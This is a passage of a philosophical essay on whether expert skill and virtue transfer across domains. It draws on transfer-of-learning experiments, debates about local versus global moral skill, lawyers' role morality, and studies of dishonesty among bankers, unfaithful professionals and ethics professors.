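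Radiologists were no worse than others at finding Waldo, but in some experiments practice at one task has made people worse at another. In a 1977 study by Richard Shiffrin and Walter Schneider, participants practised for thousands of trials at detecting one set of letters among letters from another set. The researchers then swapped the sets, so that participants had to look for the letters they had learned to ignore. At first they did worse than they had as beginners, and they needed almost 2,500 trials to regain the level they had first reached after 1,500.

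In more complex skills, too, experts can have trouble when something they have learned to rely on is no longer true. Robert Sternberg and Peter Frensch reported in 1992 that when they changed the rules of bridge, better players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones. This was especially so when the change affected the structure of the game, such as who plays first in the next round, and not just the names of the suits. Garry Marchant and colleagues found in 1991 that expert accountants had more difficulty than novices in applying a new tax law that replaced an old one.

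In the bridge study, the experts' play suffered more than the novices', but the experts started with more skill to lose and may still have played better. They also recovered with practice.

Experts can also fail when the rules stay the same. Pertti Saariluoma, and later Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet, gave chess players a series of puzzles that all had the same familiar solution. The next puzzle also had a familiar solution, but it had a better, less familiar one as well. Many experts used the familiar solution and missed the better one, which weaker players sometimes found. In their 2008 paper, Bilalić and his colleagues estimated that the familiar solution could reduce experts to the level of players three standard deviations below them, but they found that it affected stronger experts less. So expertise can make people inflexible, but very great expertise seems to protect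 against this, at least in chess.

These experiments show that experience can become a handicap, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens. Shiffrin and Schneider reversed exactly what their participants had learned, and the chess puzzles were designed to mislead. Most changes that experts encounter at work conflict less with what they have learned.

### Learning that carries further

Some ways of teaching produce more transfer than others. In a chapter on training, the National Academies warn that people may do very well in training and still not learn enough for the job, because training and job conditions usually differ. One remedy is to vary the practice. In 1978 Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth had one group of eight-year-olds throw beanbags at a target three feet away, and another group throw from two feet and four feet. When both groups later threw from three feet, the second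 group was more accurate, although it had never practised at that distance. Later tests of varied practice have had mixed results, and the beanbag experiment tested transfer only between nearly identical tasks.

Comparing examples seems to help people transfer what they learn between less similar domains. In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) gave some students a second story along with the fortress story and asked them to write down how the two were alike. In the second story, people put out a large fire by spraying it from several sides. These students were more likely to solve the tumour puzzle, both before and after a hint, than students who had read one relevant story and one irrelevant one. They had probably worked out the general idea of combining weak forces from several directions and recognised the tumour as another case of it. Catrambone and Holyoak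 (1989) also found that transfer improves when people compare examples and form a better general idea of what the examples share.

Comparing examples can even help people use what they already know. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) reports that people who had just compared two examples of the same negotiating strategy were better at recalling an event from their own past that fitted that strategy. The comparison gave them a more general description to match their memories against.

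This is the best evidence that learning can transfer from one subject to another. It doesn't conflict with the disappointing results of brain training, because the students with two stories learned an idea that applied to the new problem, while people who practise remembering lists may learn only how to remember lists.

In 1986 the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts, who perform familiar tasks quickly and accurately, from adaptive experts, who also understand why their methods work and can change them when conditions change. For example, a routine cook can make a hundred dishes perfectly but doesn't know what to do without eggs, while an adaptive cook knows what the eggs were for and finds a substitute. Hatano and Inagaki thought that people are more likely to become adaptive if their work varies, if they are free to experiment, and if those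 around them care about understanding as well as results. Hatano had also found that abacus masters could remember long strings of digits but had only ordinary memory for letters and the names of fruit.

The distinction is helpful, but it explains nothing if we identify adaptive experts only by seeing that they adapt. Researchers would need to measure experts' understanding first and then change the task. Judd did something like this with beginners when he gave one group the explanation before moving the target.

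Ordinary tests may also miss some transfer, because most experiments measure how well people do at a new task straight away. Thorndike and Woodworth noticed in 1901 that practice might not make someone better at a second task but might still help her learn it faster, though they did not test this. A 2005 chapter, *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer*, takes up the idea by treating transfer partly as readiness to learn. It begins with school superintendents who wanted their students to be able to keep learning on their own after they left school, which a test of what students can already do would not measure.

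John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz describe a study in which fifth-graders and college students each had to plan how to save the bald eagle in their state. Both groups' plans were poor, so by the usual measure, the college students' education had not transferred. But when the researchers asked what they would want to find out next, the fifth-graders asked what eagles eat and how big they are, while the college students asked what kind of habitat eagles need and which other species they depend on. The college students seemed better prepared to learn how to solve the problem.

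Schwartz and Taylor Martin tested this kind of readiness in 2004. Some school students tried to invent their own method of comparing scores from different tests, while others learned a standard method and practised it. Later, some students in each group found a worked example of a new method among their test questions. Of these students, those who had tried to invent their own method solved a problem requiring the new one about twice as often as those who had practised the standard method. But the lesson and the test were both about statistics, so the experiment does not show that learning one subject well makes it easier to learn an unrelated one.

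## What limited transfer means for virtue

Skill theorists often support their view with research on expertise, so they also have to deal with its findings on transfer. The philosopher Daniel Kilov thinks these findings count against the claim that virtues are skills. Shepherd takes no side on that claim, but thinks the findings show that nobody can be morally excellent in every part of life.

### Kilov's dilemma

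In *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, Kilov calls expertise brittle because experts often cannot use their ability in a similar domain or cope with changes in their own. In 2023 he based an argument about virtue on this idea.

1. Virtues are supposed to explain what people do, so they must work across different contexts, including new ones.
2. Expert skills often fail in new situations, and sometimes they make experts do worse than novices.
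3. If virtues are expert skills, they will therefore often fail in new situations too.
4. So skill theorists must give up either the claim that virtues explain conduct across contexts or the claim that virtues are expert skills.

Kilov supports the second premise with many of the studies of radiologists, surgeons, bridge players and chess players, and with cases from outside the laboratory. Professional baseball players routinely hit balls travelling at over 153 kilometres an hour, but they could not hit pitches from the softball champion Jennie Finch, who threw a larger ball at about 110. Some firefighters have died running from a fire because they held on to heavy tools, even though firefighters learn to drop them. Survivors said that letting go felt wrong.

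One might reply that experts adapt all the time, since a chess master can play well in positions nobody has seen. Kilov's answer starts from a well-known story about the Sphex wasp, which leaves its prey at the entrance to its burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the prey. If someone has moved the prey a few inches, the wasp drags it back and inspects the burrow again, and it will do this over and over. (Kilov notes that real wasps are usually less mechanical.) A wasp with many extra rules, such as "if you have already inspected the burrow, drag the prey in", would cope with nearly everything it normally met, but would be helpless whenever something happened that no rule covered.

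Kilov calls this wasp "sphexible" and thinks experts are like it, because they have built up an enormous stock of prepared responses. Kilov thinks virtue requires true flexibility, which is the ability to find a new and suitable response to something outside one's experience. For example, a manager may have learned to be fair about pay, holidays and promotions. If an employee asks for time off for a religious festival the manager has never heard of, a stock of earlier decisions may not help, but understanding what made those decisions fair would.

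The distinction is useful, but Kilov makes it too sharp. People always bring some existing ideas to a new situation. The students who compared two stories and then solved the tumour puzzle had no prepared response to tumours, but they used a principle they had just learned. Kilov's evidence shows that experts often lack this kind of understanding or fail to use it in time, but it does not show that a skill cannot include it.

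Kilov's examples do point to a real moral danger. A lawyer who has spent thirty years keeping clients' secrets may keep one that puts a child at risk, much as the firefighters held on to their tools. Kilov also has a good answer to skill theorists who say that virtue is broad but rare. The people in many of these studies were already experts, so a moral expert who resembled them would be brittle too.

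The remaining option is to give up breadth, which Kilov regards as giving up what is central to virtue ethics. The loss seems smaller than he suggests. The nurse's candour towards patients explains what she tells them, even when a patient has an illness she has never come across. It gives us no reason to expect an honest tax return from her, but a trait can explain a great deal without explaining everything a person does. Defenders of local virtue can therefore give up breadth, but skill theorists who want virtue to guide a whole life cannot.

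### Shepherd on global and local moral skill

Shepherd begins with someone who wants to become as morally good as possible, as an athlete wants to become as good as possible at a sport. Most adults are morally competent, meaning that they can usually tell right from wrong and do what is right. Moral skill would be far above this, as a professional ice hockey star is far above a middle-aged father who plays at weekends. A person with *global* moral skill would have that level of ability in all or most of life.

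Shepherd argues that no one can acquire global moral skill, because there are far too many morally important domains to master. Complex skills take a long time to learn, and what people learn stays largely within its domain. A hockey player starts almost from scratch at chess, and a morally skilled professor would start almost from scratch on a battlefield. Learning a skill also requires stable feedback, which moral decisions rarely provide, as Jacobson argued about decisions that affect a whole life.

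Moral learning is at a further disadvantage because people act well or badly wherever they go, and different places reward different conduct. A basketball player does not pick up bad basketball habits in a classroom, but a salesman who is trying to be more candid with his wife may spend every working day earning commission by exaggerating.

Shepherd thinks local moral skill is possible, since some domains have recurring situations and fairly clear feedback, but that it is unreliable. He explains why using Nguyen's idea of agential modes. Someone in an agential mode concentrates on certain goals and the abilities she needs to reach them. A domain like teaching sets goals for everyone in it, and a mode is one person's way of taking up those goals. A single domain may require several modes. A parent, for example, might need to be a friend, a disciplinarian and a defender in one afternoon.

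The teacher in Nguyen's example had to notice that his current mode no longer fitted when his student turned out to be in distress. People get little practice at such switches, because moral reasons can arise in any role and often call for abilities that belong to a different role. Shepherd compares local moral skill to returning a serve in tennis, where even the best players often fail because they have little time and information. He says he works hard at being a good parent but does not know whether he is skilled at it.

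Shepherd uses the ski patroller and the professor to argue that moral excellence transfers little. But he also expects the patroller's moral abilities to be useful to a rafting guide, and perhaps to a waiter in a busy restaurant. Waiting tables and ski patrolling share almost no technical skills, but both involve dealing with impatient strangers, so they can require similar moral skills. If such overlap is common, people need fewer separate moral skills than there are domains, which weakens the argument that there are too many to master.

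It is also hard to tell how much of what the two would lack is moral. The professor, though concerned, might say something alarming to a skier with a broken leg because she lacks the medical knowledge to judge how serious the injury is. Shepherd himself suggests that nobody could be a morally skilled ski patroller without being good at skiing and at managing danger. The patroller's likely mistakes at the university are better evidence for Shepherd's view. He might not notice that a student agrees with him only because she is worried about her marks. This would be a failure of moral perception, and he would probably need experience of universities to correct it.

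### Whether competence is enough

Alfano (2021) argues in *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue* that moral feedback is often slow, mixed or wrong. For instance, police may beat people who protest for a just cause. In reply, Stichter accepts that moral skill is hard to acquire, but he thinks education should aim to get everyone above a minimum threshold of virtue. He expects this to be easier, because people get clearer feedback when they act immorally than when they fall slightly short of excellence.

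Alfano finds the idea of a threshold sensible. He also wonders whether people could divide the moral labour, with one supplying the courage and another the kindness, but he is sceptical. Such a division would be little help to someone who needed courage when she was alone.

Shepherd asks why anyone should talk of skill if competence is the goal. Stichter could answer that a competent driver has a skill without being a racing driver. But a competent driver can drive in towns she has never visited, whereas the nurse is well above any reasonable threshold with patients and below it with the tax office. Her feedback on tax is also misleading, because unless someone audits her, the only result she sees each spring is that she saves money. People get no clear feedback on wrongdoing that nobody discovers. This reply lowers the level of ability that virtue requires, but it does not explain how that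 ability would extend to other areas of life.

### Does honesty transfer like chess?

Kilov and Shepherd both rely on evidence about non-moral skills, but virtues probably transfer better, because similar people, temptations and feelings turn up in most parts of life, while chess and hockey share very little. A woman who has learned to bear the embarrassment of admitting a mistake to a patient may find it easier to tell her husband that she has dented the car. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict some transfer in such a case.

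The low correlations between Hartshorne and May's honesty tests suggest that two situations can look alike to an observer and still tempt people in different ways. For example, someone who has overcome her fear of blame may be as greedy as ever. The correlations are a reason for caution about transfer, but they do not measure it directly, because nobody taught the children one kind of honesty and then tested another.

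In the nurse's case, the ward and the tax return differ on all six dimensions of context in Barnett and Ceci's taxonomy of transfer.

| Context | Telling a patient about a wrong dose | Filling in the tax return |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Medicines and doses | Income and expenses |
| Place | The ward | Home |
| Time | Part of everyday work | Once a year |
| Purpose | Caring for the patient | Settling what she owes |
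| Social setting | Face to face with the person affected | Alone |
| Format | Speech | Figures on a form |

By this measure the tax return is a very distant test of what she has learned at work. But the taxonomy also covers what kind of thing she learned. If she learned a procedure at the hospital, such as informing the doctor, recording the error and then telling the patient, none of it applies to tax, but if she learned that people who rely on her word are entitled to the truth, that applies directly. The change to look for would be in how she approaches the form, not how quickly she fills it in.

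The remaining dimension is whether the nurse has to notice for herself that the principle is relevant. Many of Gick and Holyoak's students solved the tumour puzzle only after a hint, and a friend could give the nurse a similar hint by asking why patients deserve the truth and the tax office does not. If she is taken aback and corrects the return, she already had the principle but had failed to apply it, much like those students. But she might instead see the point and go on cheating, which the transfer experiments would not explain, because the people in them were trying to get the right answer. To report her true income, she would need the willingness to do it rather than more practice.

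This suggests that a commitment may transfer differently from a technique. The nurse's technique for breaking bad news, which might include sitting down, using short sentences and waiting for questions, depends on the details of hospital life. A commitment not to deceive people who trust her gives her a reason to be truthful even in situations she has never met. She may still fail to act on it if she is frightened or does not see that it applies.

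Skill theorists could use this distinction to reply to Kilov that virtue gets its breadth from commitment, even if its techniques are brittle. But then the breadth would come from something that studies of expertise mostly do not measure. Those who hold that virtues simply are skills would also have to show that the commitment is part of the skill, as Birondo argues it is in medicine and other complex forms of expertise.

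### Teaching ethics and measuring conduct

There is little direct evidence on whether moral learning carries over to new settings. In a draft review, *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only two laboratory studies of honesty and two economics studies of donations to student charities that bore directly on the effects of university ethics teaching. These studies suggested no overall effect on conduct, but he thought there was too little research to draw a conclusion.

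He later helped run a controlled trial. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in a paper also called *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch an optional video, and then met for a 50-minute discussion. The researchers used anonymised meal-card records to track the students' food purchases that semester without their knowledge. According to Scientific American, they chose meat partly because students' opinions about it are unstable and their purchases are easy to measure.

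The students who had studied the ethics of eating meat later bought less of it. Another trial published that year, by Jalil and colleagues, had a similar result. Schwitzgebel might have expected a smaller effect, since he told UC Riverside (2020) there was some evidence that ethics teaching typically has little impact on real-world choices.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021) describes a follow-up by the same three researchers with 730 students in three more classes. Meat purchases fell again, but the records covered only 113 students. All the students had read the same argument for vegetarianism, so there was no comparison group to show whether purchases would have fallen anyway. The students could also pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day, and 39 per cent did. The proportion ranged from none to 81 per cent across discussion groups, and the teaching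 assistants thought social pressure was a likely reason.

These trials show that an ethics lesson can affect what people do outside the classroom, when they don't know anyone is checking. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the place and the purpose changed but the subject did not, since the students had discussed meat and then bought less of it. The meal-card records could not show whether they also became more generous or honest. Such a lesson probably changes an opinion more than it trains a skill. To test the local reply, researchers would have to train people in a virtue in one part of their lives, as the nurse's work trained her to be candid with patients, and then measure it in another.

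### Whether one good act leads to another

Psychologists have done more research on whether doing one good thing affects what people do next. They call it moral licensing when people then behave worse, as though they had earned the right to, and moral consistency when they behave better. In 2001 Monin and Miller reported that people were more likely to express discriminatory attitudes in an imaginary hiring decision if they had just had a chance to reject prejudiced statements. A large replication also found this effect, but it was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 in the original study.

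If licensing were common, the nurse's honesty at work might encourage her to cheat on her taxes. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken and colleagues, 2015) estimated the average effect at 0.31 standard deviations, but it included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) also included studies designed to test for consistency. Across 217 results from 31,242 participants, the average effect of an initial good act was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

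This average combines opposite results that partly cancel out. Consistency appeared reliably only when researchers followed a small request for help with a larger one. In a 1979 study by Foss and Dempsey, for example, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. The effect across such studies was 0.44 standard deviations. Licensing appeared reliably only when the second act was a wrong, such as cheating. That effect was 0.25 standard deviations, and it may disappear after accounting for unpublished studies.

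Ferguson and colleagues also compared pairs of acts from the same moral domain with pairs from different ones. Licensing seemed more likely when the domains differed, as when people made an environmentally friendly choice and then had a chance to cheat, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for other features of the studies. Bad acts did not reliably lead to more bad acts. People who had done something wrong, or had recalled or imagined doing so, were somewhat more likely than others to do good when they had the chance. These findings give little reason to think that the nurse's cheating will make her less honest with patients.

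Licensing may depend on having an audience. Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments and found an effect of 0.65 standard deviations when other people were watching and 0.13 when nobody was. After a correction for publication bias, the estimates were 0.51 and −0.01, though the first is very uncertain. People may relax their standards once they have made a good impression on someone. The nurse fills in her tax form alone, so licensing probably doesn't explain what she writes on it.

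Some of these experiments also bear on whether commitments transfer more widely than other things people learn. Effron and Conway proposed that a good act leads to consistency when it makes people think about their values or long-term commitments, and to licensing when they think only about the act itself. Consistent with this, Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, cites a study by Susewind and Hoelzl in which people who saw their earlier conduct as progress towards a moral goal tended to relax afterwards, while people who saw it as a sign of commitment tended to stay consistent.

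But Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference of this kind across the studies they analyzed, and Donnelly says it is not well understood when each effect occurs. The experiments were not a strong test, because thinking about one's values during a study is very different from living by a commitment for twenty years. It is still plausible that commitments transfer more widely than techniques, but these experiments have not shown that they do.

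## Professional virtue and general good character

A surgeon might be patient, truthful and brave with everyone she operates on, and still cheat her business partner. A kind and honest man might make a poor doctor because he can't bring himself to tell patients that they are dying. A defender of local virtue would expect cases like these. Some professions also seem to demand conduct that would be wrong in anyone else. Soldiers kill strangers, and defence lawyers sometimes try to make truthful people look unreliable. If good soldiers and lawyers have to do such things, moral excellence at work might even conflict with being a good person, not just fail to spread to the rest of life.

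Philosophers have mostly asked whether a trait can be a virtue in a role and a vice outside it. Psychologists and economists have asked whether people who behave badly in one part of life tend to behave badly in another.

### Virtues that serve a profession's goal

*Virtue Ethics and Professional Roles* (Oakley and Cocking, 2001) discusses the idea that people see some traits as vices in ordinary life but praise them as virtues in professionals. Detachment is a likely example. We would think badly of a man who stayed calm while his daughter screamed in pain, but we want a surgeon to stay calm.

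*A virtue ethics approach to professional roles*, a chapter of the book, explains when such traits are virtues. The profession must be committed to a key human good, meaning one that plays a crucial part in a flourishing life, and the role must help achieve the profession's goal. Medicine meets the first condition because health is such a good. A surgeon's detachment is therefore a virtue insofar as it helps her treat patients, but not when it keeps her from noticing that a patient is terrified. The role of a doctor in a Nazi camp failed the second condition because it worked against medicine's goal.

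Professionals need not think about this goal all the time. Oakley and Cocking say that people can follow a "regulative ideal". *A practical philosophy for doctors*, a review of their book, explains this as a standard of excellence that someone has absorbed so well that she can adjust her motives and conduct to fit it. A doctor with such an ideal may be thinking about her fee when she recommends a treatment, but she will drop the recommendation once she sees that it would not help the patient.

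This account adds to MacIntyre's account of practices and Dougherty's account of roles by requiring a role to pass a test from outside it. Even if people exercise a role virtue only at work, it is a virtue because it contributes to human life in general. The account is less helpful about people whom the role harms. The goal of law is presumably justice, but a lawyer who humiliates a truthful witness and one who refuses to may both believe they are serving it.

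### Loyalty to a client

The American legal scholar Charles Fried defended the lawyer's partisanship in a 1976 article, "The Lawyer as Friend". Kennedy (2025) recalls in a tribute that Fried compared lawyers to "special purpose" friends. Nobody thinks that we must care about strangers as much as about our friends, and Fried argued that we may reserve part of our concern for whomever we choose. A lawyer gives hers to her client, even if other people need or deserve it more.

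Williams, in *Politics and Moral Character*, finds the comparison hard to believe. He objects that nobody gets paid to be a friend, and that an honourable person might not have friends who are like some lawyers' clients or who expect what those clients expect. The point about payment seems weak, since nurses also get paid and many care about their patients. The second point is better, because if a friend asked us to frighten a truthful witness, most of us would think he was asking too much of friendship.

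A different defence relies on institutions rather than friendship. Dare (1998), in *Virtue Ethics and Legal Ethics*, starts from the fact that citizens disagree deeply about what is good. They can still live together if they settle disputes by procedures that all of them can regard as fair, and the law supplies many of these procedures. A lawyer who follows her own moral views instead replaces the public process with her private judgement. Clients also need to know in advance what moral code their lawyer will follow, which requires a public code that is the same for every lawyer. Dare therefore defends the "standard conception" of the lawyer's role, on which lawyers may have to do things at work that would be wrong at home.

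Some legal scholars want to bring professional virtue and general good character closer together. Gerald Postema complains that the standard conception cuts lawyers off from their wider moral experience, and Anthony Kronman thinks a good lawyer needs the practical wisdom Aristotle described. Dare has a good reply for the case of a lawyer who is tempted to argue half-heartedly for a client whose politics she dislikes. The reply is weaker when the issue is how lawyers treat other people, because a public and uniform code could just as well forbid lawyers to bully witnesses.

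In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), the philosopher David Luban argues that a role is not an excuse in itself. The lawyer's duty justifies her act, her role justifies the duty, and the legal system justifies the role, so the excuse can be no stronger than the case for the system. If adversarial courts are merely no worse than the alternatives, that is too weak a reason to seriously harm someone. Luban makes a large exception for criminal defence, where a single person faces the power of the state.

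In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum argues that a role can change what we call an act without changing what the act does to its victim. He discusses Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris under the king and then under the Revolution. Sanson could truthfully say that he was carrying out sentences, but he was also killing people. A lawyer can likewise say that she is only testing the evidence, when she is also trying to make a jury believe something false. To justify this, she needs a reason that would still count outside her role as a lawyer.

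### What a role does to the person in it

Williams thinks it is more useful to ask what kind of people a system needs and what kind it produces. He sets out an argument with an unwelcome conclusion.

1. Enforcing some legal rights involves morally disagreeable acts.
2. It is bad if people cannot enforce the legal rights they have.
3. Enforcing many of these rights takes lawyers.
4. Any lawyer who is really effective at this must be "fairly horrible".
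5. Therefore it is good that some lawyers are fairly horrible.

Richard Wasserstrom, another critic of the standard conception, was inclined to reject the second step and leave some rights unenforced. Fried rejects the fourth step by describing the same behaviour as loyalty. Others reject the fourth step by arguing that professional acts are not personal, so they reveal nothing about the lawyer's character. Williams answers that a person's profession is itself a personal fact about her.

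He adds that if some lawyers are horrible, the public need not worry very much, because their work has clear limits and their own clients have no reason to complain. He worries more about politicians, because their work has no such limits and they conceal things from the voters they serve. His reassurance about lawyers assumes that they are horrible only at work. If they are also horrible at home, their husbands, for example, might have reason to worry.

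Williams accepts politicians who are sometimes willing to do disagreeable things. A politician may have good reason to break a promise to an ally, for instance, but the ally is still wronged and entitled to complain. Williams wants politicians who see this and are reluctant to do such things even when they must. People without this "habit of reluctance" are unlikely to refrain from disagreeable acts when they are unnecessary. He also thinks reluctance is an accurate response, because the wrong is real.

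The habit could explain how someone can do hard things in a role without becoming a worse person, but it is not a role virtue. A barrister who has it has kept some of her ordinary moral sense at work. Williams also points out that judges are usually former advocates, so the legal system depends on partisan people becoming impartial. An advocate whose moral abilities were wholly local would have little to draw on when she became a judge, and one whose partisanship spread easily would go on taking sides. The promotion works best for advocates who were partisan because they cared about fair trials.

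### A truthful witness

Suppose a man on trial for burglary has pleaded not guilty but privately told his lawyer that he did it. A neighbour testifies that she saw him climb out of the window, and the lawyer knows she is right. The neighbour is seventy and was convicted of shoplifting at nineteen. The street was dark, and she had left her glasses indoors. In many legal systems, the lawyer may test the prosecution's evidence but may not tell the court anything the lawyer knows to be false.

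The lawyer could ask about the light, the distance and the glasses. She could also bring up the shoplifting and question the neighbour so quickly that the neighbour gets too flustered to answer clearly. Ordinary honesty seems to count against both approaches, because either way the lawyer hopes the jury will doubt something true.

But lawyers have a good reason to ask the questions about eyesight. If they asked them only when they believed their clients, a lawyer who didn't ask would be telling the jury that her client was guilty. Guilty people would then stop confiding in their lawyers, and so would some innocent people who looked guilty. Everyone, including the neighbour, has an interest in living where the state must prove its case. This reason also counts outside the courtroom, so it meets Applbaum's demand, and it fits both Luban's exception for criminal defence and Oakley and Cocking's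 test. The neighbour may still be upset that nobody believed her, and the lawyer ought to regret that.

The case for bringing up the shoplifting is much weaker. A theft fifty years ago has nothing to do with whether the neighbour could see the window, so mentioning it helps the client only if it misleads the jury or frightens the neighbour. This is a problem for Fried's model, because a loyal friend with no other concerns would use whatever worked.

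Role virtue and general virtue therefore conflict over the shoplifting if we think of the role as pure loyalty, but not if we think of it as serving justice. To decide how far the questioning should go, we would need facts such as how many innocent people hard cross-examination saves and how many witnesses it deters from coming forward. We would also need to judge how many guilty people a society should let go to avoid convicting one innocent person. A lawyer cannot settle that from experience of cross-examination, just as a commander cannot learn from firefighting how much her marriage matters.

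Two lawyers might ask the neighbour the same questions about her glasses. One dislikes this and is frank with everyone at home. The other enjoys it, and uses the same tricks on her husband when he asks where she has been. An observer in court could not tell them apart. The frank lawyer behaves differently at work and at home, but one set of commitments covers both, so her life still has unity.

### Bankers reminded of their work

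A profession's actual habits may be worse than its ideals. *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal, 2014) reports an experiment with 128 employees of a large international bank. Some answered seven questions about their jobs, while the others answered questions about things like how much television they watched. Each then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results online. Each winning toss was worth about $20, but participants received the money only if they had won at least as much as a randomly chosen person from an earlier trial.

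Nobody could tell whether any one banker had lied, but an honest group should win about half its tosses. Bankers who had answered questions about television reported winning 51.6 per cent, close to chance. Those who had been thinking about their jobs reported 58.2 per cent. They would have had to report about 16 per cent of their losing tosses as wins to get that figure from a fair coin. Thinking about work had no significant effect on 133 people from other industries. Questions about banking had no significant effect on 222 students either, so the thought of money alone probably was not the cause.

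According to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*, Maréchal wanted to know whether banks make people dishonest or dishonest people choose banking. Both groups were bankers, assigned at random, so a difference between them cannot come from who goes into banking. But random assignment does not show where the bankers' idea of work came from. Some may have joined the bank already thinking of work as a place where people make money by any means.

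Like the seminary and obedience studies, the experiment tested each person only once, so it does not measure breadth. But it does suggest that honesty can depend on the role a person has in mind, which the simplest version of the local view leaves out. All the participants faced the same coin-tossing task, which had nothing to do with banking, so if their honesty varied, it varied with that role and not with the situation.

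Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, repeated the experiment with 620 commercial bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East. Thinking about work made no significant difference in either place. In the Asia Pacific sample, bankers claimed more wins than a fair coin would probably give whether or not they had work in mind, so some in each group cheated.

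One possible explanation is that the questions failed to make people think about banking. To check this, both research teams gave the bankers incomplete words to finish. The Asia Pacific bankers who had answered questions about work formed more banking words than the others, so the questions seem to have worked on them. In the Middle East the questions had no clear effect, but the check may have been faulty, because many people there completed the puzzle for "broker" as "cooker", a local word for a stove.

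The choice of banks is a bigger problem. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019) reports that the researchers approached 27 institutions, including 14 investment banks, but only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Cohn and his colleagues replied that banks with a history of misconduct were less likely to agree. Ritter's *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* (2019) reports that the bank in their own study had been in several prominent legal disputes over its business practices. The original result may therefore be true of that bank, or it may have been a fluke in a fairly small sample. Either way, it is not good evidence that banking in general makes people dishonest.

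### Infidelity and misconduct at work

In 2015, hackers published the user records of Ashley Madison, a website for married people who want affairs. The leak let researchers compare the same people's conduct at home and at work on a large scale. Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019), in *Personal infidelity and professional conduct in 4 settings*, used names and credit card billing addresses to find paying users among several groups of American professionals. They then compared people who had records of misconduct or faced fraud charges with similar people in the same line of work or area.

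| Group | Had paid accounts | Comparison group | Had paid accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960 Chicago police officers with substantial complaints | 2.9% | Officers in the same district with at most one complaint, never upheld | 1.3% |
| 1,319 financial advisers with recent misconduct | 3.3% | Advisers in the same firm and county with clean records | 1.4% |
| 613 defendants in federal fraud and insider-trading suits | 4.1% | Financial advisers in the same county | 2.3% |

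The comparison groups were also similar in age or experience. The differences for police officers and advisers are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference for defendants is less certain. Griffin and his colleagues studied large companies too. In a typical year, 5.6 per cent of them faced a shareholder lawsuit or had misstated their accounts. The risk was about twice as high if the chief executive or chief financial officer had paid to use the site.

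The police result did not depend on complaints about domestic abuse or other off-duty behaviour. If it had, the researchers might have been comparing two measures of officers' private lives.

The link is weak, because even the doubled risk is small. Expressed as a correlation, the difference in paid accounts among the police officers is only about 0.06. This is not directly comparable with the 0.2 among Hartshorne and May's tests, because so few officers had accounts that the correlation could not have been higher than about 0.15 even if every user had been in the misconduct group. But about 97 per cent of the officers with substantial complaints had no paid account, though some of them may have arranged affairs in other ways, which the study could not detect.

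Financial advisers with an account on the website had roughly twice the odds of misconduct, whereas earlier research had found that advisers with past misconduct were five times as likely as others to offend. Past misconduct at work was therefore a better predictor of misconduct at work than having an account. We would expect this if traits are partly local and partly general, although an official record is also a better measure than a website account.

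Griffin and his colleagues conclude that their findings support the classical view that virtues like honesty influence people across very different contexts. This is the most natural explanation. A man willing to deceive his wife may be willing to deceive his clients for the same reason. But a taste for risk, which is not a moral trait, would produce the same pattern.

Opportunity could also produce the link between infidelity and misconduct. An adviser who travels a lot and works without much supervision has more chances both to have affairs and to misuse clients' money. Comparing advisers in the same firm and county reduces this problem but does not remove it. The link may also partly reflect who gets caught. A careless man pays for the website with his own credit card and leaves evidence of his frauds, while a careful man may have affairs and commit fraud without appearing in either set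 of records.

Selection may also explain the link, especially for executives, because a company that already bends the rules may prefer a chief executive who does too. If a company's culture explained everything, its other senior managers should also have been more likely to use the site, but Griffin and his colleagues found no link between those managers' accounts and company misconduct. They admit they cannot fully rule out such selection. The police and adviser results are harder to explain away, and they make it unlikely that private and professional conduct are entirely separate. Researchers could test whether honesty connects the two by following people who move to more closely supervised jobs and seeing whether their private conduct still predicts how they behave there.

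### Ethics professors

If thinking well about morality made people good, ethics professors would behave better than their colleagues. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked the professors about eight matters, including voting, keeping in touch with one's mother, eating meat, donating blood and organs, giving to charity and answering students' e-mails. For some of these, they could also check what the professors did.

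*The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) reported that the ethicists held somewhat stricter moral views but did not behave significantly better than both of the other groups on any issue. Overall, their conduct was also no more consistent with their opinions. The two matched most closely on voting and least on charity.

BioEdge (2025) reports that ethicists answered 62 per cent of the researchers' e-mails and professors outside philosophy answered 58 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98 per cent of students' e-mails answered about 64 per cent of these, which shows why it was important to check. A later survey of 417 German-speaking professors, which Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) describes, used similar methods and again found ethicists no better on most issues.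 The main exception was eating meat, the subject on which a single class had also changed students' behaviour.

These comparisons are between groups, so they are weak evidence about whether an individual professor is equally good in different parts of life. They are better evidence about whether skill in moral argument carries over to ordinary conduct, and it does not seem to very much. Studying ethics could still improve conduct if people who find it hard to behave well are drawn to the field and their studies bring them up to the average, but nothing in these comparisons supports that guess.

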